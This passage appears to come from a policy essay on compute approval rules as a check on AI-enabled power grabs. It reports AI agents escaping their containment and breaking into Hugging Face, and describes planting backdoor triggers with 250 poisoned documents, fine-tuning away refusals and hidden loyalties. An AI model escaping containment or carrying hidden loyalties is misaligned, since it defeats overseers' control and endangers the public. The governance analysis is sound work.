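Stanford HAI reports a lower share for Nvidia than Sastry and colleagues' 90 per cent because it counts all AI computing power, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

ASML's engineers work inside its customers' factories, and its chipmaking machines need a steady supply of parts. The company reportedly assured Dutch officials in 2024 that it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This would give ASML a fast veto over a chip factory, but not over chips already sold. Nvidia could withhold updates to firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip. The owner would then lose repairs and security fixes, but the chip would keep running on the installed version.

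The suppliers also depend on one another, which makes refusing to supply a customer riskier. TSMC needs ASML's machines, and ASML's San Diego factory makes the light sources for the company's most advanced machines. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from serving American customers, an American president could block exports of those light sources.

### Export controls

Governments already use these dependencies as vetoes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and barred Americans from helping advanced chip factories there without a licence. American toolmakers withdrew engineers within days. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, including memory made in South Korea with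 American technology. Some members of Congress also want chips to report their location so that officials can track them after a sale.

The US government has also backed down on chip export controls. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

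These controls show that suppliers can withhold chips, memory and servicing from a whole country. But Nvidia wanted to sell, and the US government stopped it. *Digital Disintegration* explains such controls as part of states' effort to confront the power of private AI firms. It describes emerging "techno-blocs", groups of countries that coordinate control over key inputs and exclude outsiders. This is discouraging for anyone worried about a coup in Washington, because only foreign governments could use such a veto against the president.

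China's experience also shows the limits of refusing to supply. In May 2025, more than two years after the 2022 controls, China still had 15 per cent of the performance of the world's AI clusters, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling, weaker chips, earlier purchases and Huawei's own products all helped. The controls probably slowed China down, but even several governments acting together didn't stop it from building large clusters.

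### What a refusal leaves running

The growth of AI computing gives a rough measure of how quickly a supply cut would set a buyer back. Stanford HAI estimates that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If suppliers cut off one buyer whose computing capacity would otherwise have grown at that rate, after t years it would have a fraction 3.3^(−t) of the capacity it would have had. That is about 98 per cent after a week, 74 per cent after three months and 30 per cent after a year.

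In absolute terms, the buyer loses almost no computing power at first. The chips it already has keep running, and it can still install any it has in storage. A plotter who expected a refusal could also order extra chips beforehand. A coup that took a month would be over before the suppliers' refusal had much effect.

Supporters reply that even a threat that takes effect slowly can deter, because someone who seizes power usually wants to keep it. A ruler whose position depended on having better AI than everyone else would fall behind rivals abroad. Within a year of the cut-off, the rivals' compute would have more than tripled while the ruler's stayed the same.

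A threatened delay might also deter companies that the plotter needs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt American data centre worth roughly 10 billion dollars over its life. Opening three months late would cost it about 178 million dollars, and opening a year late about 543 million. The one-year loss is about 5 per cent of the data centre's value, and more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. A cloud provider might refuse a suspicious customer to avoid such a loss, but the same loss is unlikely to deter a plotter who expects to end up governing a country.

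The threat to withhold supplies also has to be believable. Suppliers would have to keep refusing a rich customer after the coup had succeeded, when refusing could no longer prevent it. The H20 reversal suggests that a ruler could reasonably hope for a deal.

### Developers that own their supply

Separate ownership provides a quick check only when a developer rents its compute. If a developer buys its own data centres, no outside owner can quickly cut off its compute. The only remaining check is a slower one, its dependence on suppliers such as TSMC and ASML.

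Google has gone furthest in this direction, since it designs its own chips and owns its data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. TSMC and the memory makers could still hold back its next generation of chips.

SpaceX now rents data-centre capacity to Google as well as Anthropic, as Epoch AI notes. It also wants to make chips. State of the Future's newsletter *Consensus Capital* describes plans for a factory called Terafab, which would cost 55 billion dollars in its first phase and possibly 119 billion in total. Intel joined as manufacturing partner in April 2026. The factory would supply Tesla's cars and robots as well as SpaceX's data centres. If it succeeded, SpaceX would no longer need TSMC for those chips, but it would still need lithography machines and, for its data-centre chips, advanced memory.

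Firms elsewhere in the chain are expanding in the same way. Arm, a British company that traditionally licensed basic chip designs to others, plans to build and sell its own chips for AI data centres, according to CEPA's *AI Transforms the Chip Industry*.

Companies can also be closely tied without a merger. Tomás Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, examined all 300 possible pairs among 25 leading AI companies for partnerships and other links. Amazon rents computing to Anthropic and had invested 8 billion dollars in it by 2025. An investor of that size has a say that an ordinary supplier lacks, but it also loses money if it cuts off its customer.

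Breaking up these combinations would be difficult. AI Impacts points out that competition law generally tolerates vertical mergers and concentrates on mergers between direct competitors. Following the advice to discourage developers from designing chips would also have conflicting effects. Google's and Amazon's chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's, so without them Nvidia would have even more power over everyone else. Its refusal would be more effective, but a plotter would also gain more by capturing the company.

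### Clusters in one country and data centres abroad

Separate companies are a weaker check if they all answer to the same government. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance. The European Union had less than 5 per cent in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than the Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large AI clusters known to be operating.

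The percentages are uncertain because many clusters are missing from public records. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives October 2025 figures equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries. These add up to about 1.4 million, less than a tenth of the world total in the Stanford survey. Including the missing clusters could change each country's share, but probably wouldn't reverse the order because the American lead is so large.

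The American share of the world's AI computing capacity may not shrink much soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects China to own about 15 per cent of capacity in 2031, Europe 5 per cent and other countries 11 per cent, which would leave the United States with almost 70 per cent.

Placing data centres abroad would give another government some control over them. If an American company trained its models in Finland, the Finnish authorities could cut off the site's electricity or close it, whatever the company or the US president wanted. Building abroad need not take longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates, not counting any delay from the war in Iran. They put most of the other countries they studied at two to three years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues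 want democracies to build AI infrastructure together, mainly to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

The foreign government's consent matters only if the project can't do without the foreign site. An American leader who lost every data centre abroad would still have about three-quarters of the world's capacity at home. Foreign sites would be an effective check only if they held so much of a developer's compute that the developer couldn't move a large run back to the United States.

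Governments tend to see a foreign veto as a danger to themselves. Abecassis and colleagues urge middle-sized powers to pool their computing and avoid relying on machines that outsiders own or host, because they could restrict access. If the middle-sized powers succeeded, they would form another group of advanced AI developers outside American and Chinese control. That group would be a counterweight to a ruler in Washington or Beijing, but it wouldn't have the power to stop that ruler's data centres, and neither would anyone else abroad.

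García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, propose that countries other than the United States and China coordinate and specialise. Each might then supply something the others need, as the Netherlands does through ASML. But Washington and Beijing would have good reason to replace any foreign supplier that could obstruct them.

Building data centres abroad also carries risks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that, as AI infrastructure expands, data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. The host country also physically controls the site and could seize the chips for its own use. Of the ten countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared, the fastest builder was the United Arab Emirates, which is ruled by hereditary monarchs.

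## The case against approval gates, and for speed in national projects

A third group would let developers start large AI computing runs without anyone's approval. Some fear the approvers more than they fear the developers. Others think a country that waits for approvals will lose the race for advanced AI to one that doesn't.

### The approver as a gatekeeper

Anyone who can withhold a permission that everyone needs has power over them all. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made this argument against early proposals to license the training of advanced models. Licensing would let an unelected board decide who could build the strongest AI, which Howard thought could make the board "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

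Howard also expected licensing to strengthen the few companies that obtained licences. Their staff would have the full model, while everyone else would get a restricted service such as a chatbot. People who craved power would therefore seek jobs in those companies or in the government departments that supervised them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this gap exclusive access and list it as a risk factor for a coup. Howard and the supporters of approval rules fear much the same outcome, but disagree about whether such rules make it more likely.

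Sastry and colleagues, whose paper popularised multi-party control, conceded part of this. They wrote that such control could give every party with a veto "enormous power", and that vetoes held by many people have blocked desirable projects elsewhere, sometimes defeating the aims the vetoes were meant to serve. They also warned that companies might capture the regulator and use the state's power for their own ends.

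An approver can misuse a veto without wanting to seize power, for example to protect existing firms. Many American states require a certificate of need before a hospital can open or expand, and they let existing hospitals object. Federal competition authorities have complained for years that hospitals use these objections to keep out rivals. An AI company with a seat among the approvers, or friends there, could similarly block a competitor's training run.

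Approvers may also be tempted to sell their consent. The US government's deal with Nvidia over the H20 chip turned a security permission into a source of income. An approver could ask a developer for a cheap government contract, a job for a relative or a model that avoided certain political topics.

A hostile state might also buy a veto. From the mid-1600s, a single deputy in the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Russia, Prussia and other powers bribed deputies to do so. Only one session passed any legislation during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. Removing the veto didn't protect the country either. In 1773 Russia, Prussia and Austria made parliament meet under a special procedure that required only a majority, and it approved their seizure of about a third of the country.

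The most serious danger is that someone plotting to seize power could use the approval system to stop rivals. Suppose the rule exempts military computers, and a president controls enough approvers to block everyone else's runs. The president's project could continue on the exempt machines while its competitors waited for approval. The rule would then have created the exclusive access it was supposed to prevent, so an approval rule with a military exemption might be worse than no rule at all.

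### What quorums, narrow rules and expiry dates would change

A quorum reduces the power of each approver. If k of n approvers must consent, blocking a run takes at least n − k + 1 refusals.

| Rule | Approvers a plotter needs to start a run | Approvers a plotter needs to block a rival's run |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 of 11 | 8 | 4 |

Under a 5-of-5 rule, any approver can demand a favour, as any Polish deputy could. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the developer can ignore that approver and ask the other four. But two approvers acting together can still block the run.

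The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1, so with a fixed number of approvers, making consent harder to misuse makes refusal easier to misuse. A larger group makes both harder to misuse but slows decisions. The 4-of-5 rule looked best earlier, when the danger was a bad run, but it looks weaker against a plotter who wants to stop other people's runs.

Quorums don't fully address Howard's worry, which was about the power of the board as a whole. Supporters can reply that the power to refuse is smaller than the power to act, since the approvers would have no model of their own. That is a good answer as long as the approvers treat applicants alike. But if they let one favoured company through and stopped the rest, they would be choosing who had the strongest AI.

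Requiring approval only for large-scale AI computing limits how many people the approvers could harm. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer computers and small-scale AI work from such controls. They estimated that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres. When they wrote, renting enough of these chips for a run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least 100 million dollars, more than any individual, university laboratory or start-up could afford.

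In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) expects controls on computing to lead to mass surveillance. Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that governments would have to watch scientists continuously, because the same computer can do both harmful and useful research. He quotes Maxwell Tabarrok's remark that "[g]lobal totalitarianism is its own existential risk." Requiring consent only for large-scale computing mostly answers this complaint, because a few dozen sites that each draw as much power as a town are much easier to watch without spying on the public.

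But the rule's scope might not stay narrow. Howard pointed out that gamers around the world could link their graphics cards and train a model together. If developers began to escape the rule this way, officials would have a reason to extend it to home computers. Sastry and colleagues concede that training on linked gaming chips is possible in principle, although they thought training across very many computers was infeasible in 2024. If it becomes feasible, they advise governments to rely on other tools. But a government that had already built a monitoring system might prefer to expand it.

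Howard's main point also applies to a rule that covers only the largest runs, because the approvers would still be in charge of the systems that matter most for political power.

Expiry dates would let a country abandon the rule if it went wrong. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and controls at least once a year, because a limit that is sensible now may soon be too strict or too loose. Legislators could go further and make the whole rule lapse unless they renewed it, and restrict approvers to a single short term.

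Experience with expiring powers is mixed. In 2001 the US Congress gave investigators wider access to business records and set the power to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry date forced repeated debates, but Congress kept extending the power, which lapsed only in March 2020, more than eighteen years after it was created. An expiry date on an approval rule would also help a plotter, who could obstruct the renewal and then start the computing run legally.

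Sastry and colleagues also propose legal safeguards, including judicial review, inspectors general, protection for whistle-blowers and public reports. These would probably work better against wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. A company that was refused permission for a training run would have the money and the motive to sue. If the approvers wrongly approved a run, the people it endangered might not know about it, and might have no right to sue.

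Howard would avoid these problems by regulating harmful uses of AI but not its development. Howard would also encourage open models, which anyone can download and run, so that nobody has a monopoly. Open models could make access to AI less exclusive, but they don't give a citizen enough chips to match a government's AI workforce. And penalties for misuse don't deter a plotter who expects to control the courts.

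### An off-switch as a target

A chip that needs permission to work gives attackers a new way to stop it. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that building remote off-switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic control among the systems that use Nvidia's processors. David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote the statement in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

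Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese customers would hesitate to buy chips that Washington could turn off. But independent security researchers had made the same objection to smart electricity meters that suppliers could switch off remotely. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, whom Sastry and colleagues cite, warned in 2010 that an enemy who took over that function could black out a country without damaging any power stations.

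Attackers could also be AI systems. Sastry and colleagues mentioned in 2024 that a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, might use remote controls to disable computing infrastructure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

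In its statement, Nvidia criticises controls with a "single point" of failure but doesn't discuss a quorum. Anderson and Fuloria did suggest shared control, as in the command of nuclear weapons, along with a limit on how many meters anyone could switch off at once and a local override. A 4-of-5 rule would likewise stop a thief with one stolen key from approving a run.

Rate limits and local overrides are harder to copy. A limit on how many chips could stop at once would protect hospitals and banks from a sudden shutdown, and it could work alongside an approval rule. But a local override would defeat the rule's purpose, because the chips' owner, who would control the override, may be the plotter.

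The quorum also does little to prevent a hostile shutdown. Under a 4-of-5 rule with expiring licences, an attacker can stop a cluster without stealing any keys, by jamming two approvers' communications or locking them out of their own systems until the licence expires. Longer licences would give the approvers more time to recover, but would also let a plotter use the cluster for longer before needing new approval.

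One bug could also let an attacker bypass all five approvers if every chip checks signatures with the same software. Nvidia's own historical example, the Clipper chip, shows this kind of weakness. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators decrypt them with a key held by the government. The government split each key between two agencies so that neither could listen in alone. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that the chip protected a crucial field with a checksum of only 16 bits. Splitting the keys did not stop a user from trying forged values until one passed, then making encrypted calls that neither agency could read.

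Nvidia's objection about medical scanners and radar is weaker, because an approval rule could apply only to large data-centre clusters and leave every other chip without a lock. Whether such a lock would be secure in a data centre is an engineering question that belongs in the discussion of enforcement.

### The race with rival states

Thierer also argues that controls on AI would fail because rivals would ignore them. Many countries would never agree to hold back while their adversaries advanced. Governments were spending more on computing even as campaigners called for a pause, and outsiders could not know how much they spent in secret. Thierer therefore wants the United States to keep talking to other countries about dangerous uses of AI while matching its adversaries' capabilities.

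The strongest version of the argument assumes that a rival, perhaps one less constrained by elections and courts, will build the system anyway. It doesn't depend on fast development being safe. A quorum that protected Americans from their own president would do them little good if the delay let a foreign dictatorship dominate them. This should concern the people most worried about power grabs, since a victorious foreign ruler would be even harder to remove than a domestic one.

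In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This supports Thierer's account of why no country wants to go first, but the employees drew a different conclusion from it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together. If that effort succeeded, approvals would no longer put one country at a disadvantage.

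President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI on competitive grounds. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said in Washington on 29 September 2026, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (2026). But the large lead he claims weakens his argument, because a country that is far ahead can accept some delay. The argument from the race is strongest when the competitors are nearly level.

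China's practice also complicates the claim that rivals won't accept restrictions. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public, and Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models. This shows that some advance review is compatible with rapid progress. But the rule applies to public services, not to training, and it offers no protection against China's leaders because the officials who apply it answer to them.

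### How national projects treat speed

Official plans for AI computing mostly treat approvals as obstacles. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan under the heading "Winning the Race". It proposes to exempt many data-centre projects from full environmental review, open federal land to them and speed up permitting. It also calls for a government centre to test advanced models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers, but it doesn't require anyone's approval before a large training or inference run.

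An executive order on permits, signed the same day, applies these ideas to projects including data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A developer still needs permission for many parts of such a site, including the backup diesel generators, but not for the computing inside it. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 had taken a small step towards supervision by telling companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, though it did not make them wait for consent. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

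The Genesis Mission is a large AI project run by the American government. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, says it aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It sets officials deadlines in days, including 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of a platform that connects government supercomputers, data and AI models. The Department of Energy's overview, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), promises to solve critical problems at "unprecedented speed".

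By July 2026 the mission had grown to include more than 5 billion dollars in federal commitments and a first group of 278 projects, according to Burt (2026) in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. The consortium behind it had over 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Microsoft offered 60 million dollars, including 40 million in cloud computing and AI credits. The mission's goals include finding the causes of chronic disease, improving the power grid, and designing weapons systems faster.

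The executive order requires the department to vet the platform's users and protect the platform against intrusion, but it doesn't require independent approval of large runs. The energy secretary is responsible for the platform and answers to the president, so the mission has the single chain of command that worries supporters of multi-party control.

Most of the mission's work would probably fall below a high compute threshold. Even if the whole $5 billion went to the first 278 projects, they would receive about $18 million each on average, far less than the cost of a leading training run. But the government is also planning computers that could handle such a run. One is Solstice, which the Department of Energy announced in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory. With 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips running at full speed, it could repeat the training of Grok 4 in under a month.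 An approval rule could therefore cover the few largest runs on such machines while leaving nearly all of the mission's scientists unaffected.

Britain also emphasises speed. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, proposed to expand the country's public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030. It also proposed special zones where data centres would get planning permission and power connections sooner. The plan recommended programme directors with "significant autonomy", who could quickly assign the public computing to important projects. A single director would approve each use based on whether the research is promising, and the plan has no separate check against political misuse.

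The European Union, which plans to support up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, asks developers for more information. Its AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model has reached 10^25 operations of training, or once they know that it will. They can keep training without waiting for an answer. Requiring a quorum of officials to approve the run would add little paperwork, but it would be a large change because officials could then stop a run that they can now only ask about.

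### The promises of September and November 2026

In September 2026, according to Rugaber and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading AI firms to slow development. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger.

On 29 September, Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), by the same reporters, says the companies' main promises were to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to test them and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. According to the accord, it might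 make sense to turn these steps into law later.

An audit could give approvers some of the evidence they would need, but none of these promises gives an outsider the right to stop a run. Trump also suggested that about ten people would watch over the enterprise and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. That arrangement might restrain a reckless company, but it would do little to restrain the president, who would choose the overseer.

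Two months later OpenAI went further. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes these two principles in a commentary on the essay and thinks they amount to having no limits.

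OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier as a shared basis for limits across the industry. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that each company tests its models on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. It also found no outside verifier or government overseer in OpenAI's essay.

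Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that such a limit would cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies could respond by doing more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. By Kaplan's figures, the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. A compute threshold can include the operations in both stages, so it doesn't have this gap.

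OpenAI's proposal resembles an approval gate in that development would stop at an agreed line until someone showed that continuing was safe. It doesn't say who outside the companies would decide. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman had backed independent auditors and shared standards in September while warning against concentrating AI power in a few hands. A national leader plotting a coup would face no new obstacle if the companies were left to judge themselves and obeyed the leader's orders.

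OpenAI has nevertheless shown that a leading developer can halt some development. It paused parts of its work on its strongest models after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief.

### What a delay would cost

Three days of review before a 100-day training run would add 3 per cent to the total time. The week or two that Belfield had in mind would add 7 to 14 per cent, if the developer did nothing useful in the meantime.

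In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, opening a 100-megawatt data centre three months late costs 178 million dollars, or nearly 2 million a day. A one-gigawatt site is ten times as large, so an idle day there would cost roughly 20 million dollars.

The price of the equipment gives a similar figure. Huang told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs 50 to 60 billion dollars, about 35 billion of it for Nvidia's products. If the chips last five years and the remaining 20 billion dollars of equipment and buildings lasts fifteen, the site loses about 23 million dollars in value a day.

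At 20 million dollars a day, a three-day wait would cost 60 million, compared with 2 billion for the whole 100 days. That is a lot for a safety check, but little compared with what the companies are spending. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned a combined capital spend of more than 600 billion dollars for the year, or over 1.6 billion a day, much of it on AI.

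Wrongful refusals might cost nearly as much as the waiting. In the earlier example, a 4-of-5 rule blocked about 2 per cent of legitimate runs. If the developer lost the full value of each blocked run, the average cost would be around 45 million dollars per application, or about 450 million under a 5-of-5 rule. A corrupt approver could also charge for ending the wait, since a developer losing 20 million dollars a day might gladly pay one million.

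These are upper limits, because a site rarely has to stand idle. A developer waiting for approval could use the chips for research or to serve customers. The loss is then the difference between the value of the delayed run and the value of the work that replaces it.

Review during preparation could reduce the loss to almost nothing. Before a large run, engineers collect data, carry out small trials and test the cluster for faults. If preparation takes P days after the developer applies and the review takes R days, the review delays the run by

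max(0, R − P) days.

A two-week review would therefore cause no delay if the developer applied a month before it was ready. Approvers could likewise review the next month's renewal while the current permission was still valid.

For this to work, the plan must be reasonably settled when the developer applies. Engineers often change the code or the mix of data at the last minute, and they adjust settings during training when something goes wrong. If the signatures covered the exact code, every change to it would need new signatures. Approvers could instead approve limits on the size, purpose and users of a run, and let engineers work freely within them. Looser limits save time but make it easier to hide something.

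The effect of approval delays on a race depends on how they accumulate. A developer that trained one model after another, each for 100 days, could complete seven in about two years. Three days of unavoidable delay per run would put it three weeks behind, and two weeks per run would put it more than three months behind. Losing three weeks would matter only in a very close race, but losing three months could use up much of a modest lead, so supporters of approval gates have good reason to insist on early applications and strict deadlines for the approvers.

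If AI progress sped up, each day of delay would set a project back further. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* think AI companies may be close to automating their own research. If that made progress ten times as fast, a three-day delay would lose as much progress as a month's delay does now. A single unsupervised run would also become more dangerous, so approvals would be most valuable in the same period when they held back progress the most.

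The same solution doesn't work for inference, because most jobs are too short and too numerous to review. A three-day review takes 72 times as long as a one-hour job. ChatGPT users alone sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. Having one person review each prompt for a minute would take more than five million full-time reviewers, and requiring four signatures would take more than twenty million.

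Restricting the rule to large inference jobs would help only a little, since an operator could split a large job into small ones that looked unrelated. Approving a whole fleet, perhaps for a month at a time, would spare ordinary users any delay, but the approvers wouldn't see what the fleet did each day.

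## Whether a power grab would need a run large enough to control

An approval rule can stop a power grab only if the plotter needs a run large enough to fall under it. A plotter might train a new model, alter an existing one, or run many copies of a finished one, and these take very different amounts of compute. Most proposals assume that the dangerous step is training a new model, the largest single computation in AI development. A rule on large training runs would therefore miss much of what a plotter might do.

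### Training a new model

Someone who wants AI that nobody else has must normally train it, which is hard to do on a small scale. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development.

Estimates of the number of operations used to train AI models differ by a factor of ten. In November 2026 David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to Donald Trump, put the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. In *backslashN's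 Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that Kaplan's figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining. A commenter there noted that the strongest Claude models may have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" of them.

A rule that began at 10^26 operations would therefore have covered Grok 4, but perhaps only a few of the year's Claude models. If a plotter needs a new model, the premise behind approval rules holds fairly well, as long as the threshold isn't too high. Sastry and colleagues mention specialised military AI as an exception. A program that recognises targets for a drone might need very little compute.

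### Altering a finished model

Changing an existing model takes far less compute than training a new one. According to Ansari, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) typically takes under 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining.

A power grab may need only a small training run. Suppose a plotter fine-tunes a trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10^20 operations in total. A hundred H100 chips working at 40 per cent of full speed would finish in about four hours. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations is more than 16,000 times higher.

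A plotter could use fine-tuning to remove a model's tendency to refuse unlawful orders. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, though controls that a platform applies from outside can survive. A plotter could also fine-tune a model to have a hidden loyalty. Forethought's paper on coups warns that a whole AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, so one small fine-tuning job might affect every copy.

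Hiding the loyalty in the original training run would take almost no extra compute. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden response to a trigger phrase. The same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model was trained on over twenty times as much text. The hidden response was only gibberish, and a loyalty that had to survive testing and guide the model's behavior in unforeseen situations would presumably take more examples.

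### Running many copies

A ruler who wants AI systems to replace officials or analysts needs to run many copies of them at once. A simple calculation gives the number of copies a training cluster could run after training.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six because the computer also works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Suppose a cluster trains a model with N parameters on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same cluster could at best generate

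(6N × 20 trillion) / 2N = 60 trillion tokens.

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation. A copy that produces 100 tokens a second, far faster than anyone types, produces 864 million in 100 days. The cluster could therefore run about 70,000 copies continuously. Each copy works about five times as many hours a year as a person, so together they would work as many hours as about 350,000 people.

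Real clusters would run fewer copies. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once. When a model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators can process many conversations together so that they share each fetch, but each conversation needs its own memory, which limits how many fit.

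Figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in March 2025 give an idea of the loss. A server with eight Nvidia H800 chips generated about 14,800 tokens a second from a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. That is about 14 per cent of the chips' full speed, compared with perhaps 40 per cent in a well-run training job. Copies also have to read documents and wait for other programs, and some chips are always idle or broken. A tenth of the ideal figure, or 7,000 copies, seems a cautious estimate.

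If the model again uses a trillion parameters for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would occupy about 35,000 H100s for the 100 days. Each H100 could then run two copies at best, but on the cautious estimate each copy would need five H100s.

| Work | Copies | H100s needed at best | H100s needed on the cautious estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 advisers | 100 | 50 | 500 |
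| 1,000 hackers | 1,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| The hours of two million officials | 400,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |

About two million civilians work for the US federal government. The last row matches only their hours and doesn't show whether the copies could do the work. Still, it suggests that replacing a civil service would take about as much compute as a leading AI company has. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s.

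A thousand hackers would need at most 0.3 per cent of that fleet, and ordinary changes in customer demand could easily hide that share. Whether a thousand would be enough for a coup is unknown, and probably depends more on how far their skills exceed the defenders' than on their number.

Neither the hackers nor the officials require a new training run, so a rule that covered only training would not require consent for using the AI workforce. The approvers would have decided months earlier, when the developer might honestly have described the model as a product for businesses, and nobody would have to ask them again if a president put it to another use.

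Barnett considers it much harder to restrict the chips that could run a dangerous model than to restrict its training, partly because models are easy to copy. The leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. That advice fits AI that is dangerous in anyone's hands better than it fits a power grab, because a plotter may use the same model that millions of people use for ordinary work.

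The fleets in the table should also shrink over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates from falling prices that the number of operations needed for a given problem declines about threefold a year. At that rate, the 2 million H100s in the last row would fall to about 220,000 in two years.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union and the United States have both set compute thresholds that trigger reporting and safety duties but do not require approval. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

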